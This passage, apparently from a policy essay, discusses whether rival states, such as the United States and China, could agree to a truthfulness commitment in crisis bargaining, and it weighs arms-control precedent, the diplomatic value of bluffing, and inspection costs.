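But allies seldom bargain under threat of war, so their compliance would be weak evidence of how a rival would behave. They would also benefit less, since the gain in the valley comes from avoiding war. A rival bloc might then see the scheme as a tool of the bloc that designed it, and the 1936 convention's ban on falsehoods achieved little with the most aggressive states outside it. Egel and Vaynman recommend bilateral talks when a threat comes mainly from one state, partly because more parties make compromise harder. It makes sense to develop the tests and train the judges among allies or in a neutral forum, and to negotiate the commitment itself between the two rivals.

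Those rivals need not be great powers. Two medium-sized neighbours with a border dispute might both rely on openly published models, which would remove much of the inequality in AI between them. An outside power that wanted peace could also pay the compensation.

### Why there may be no deal

Arms control is rare. Vaynman's 225 agreements over three centuries average fewer than one a year and only slightly outnumber the wars between states. Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, although he argued that they should seek one. Their incident channel has since given them something to build on, but it took two summits to announce and does not cover truthfulness.

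A truthfulness agreement also requires more of governments than most arms treaties do. Governments regard bluffing as part of diplomacy, and the officials negotiating the ban would have to give it up themselves. The total gain in the valley is about 6% of the prize, and each government has to weigh that against inspections, exposed secrets and the chance that its rival will cheat. A state that expects to lead in AI may prefer to wait until it can learn the truth without asking its rival. When the secret is war costs or resolve, the two states could use arbitration instead.

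These objections are strongest against the last stage, a rule for crisis bargaining. The United States and China look unlikely to agree on one in the next few years, but a promise to send only true statements through the incident channel would require little of either state and no new technology. Egel and Vaynman warn against waiting for relations to improve, because states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Ferguson's comparison with the early nuclear age suggests that a serious crisis may have to come first, since the superpowers agreed to limit their strategic arsenals only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to war.
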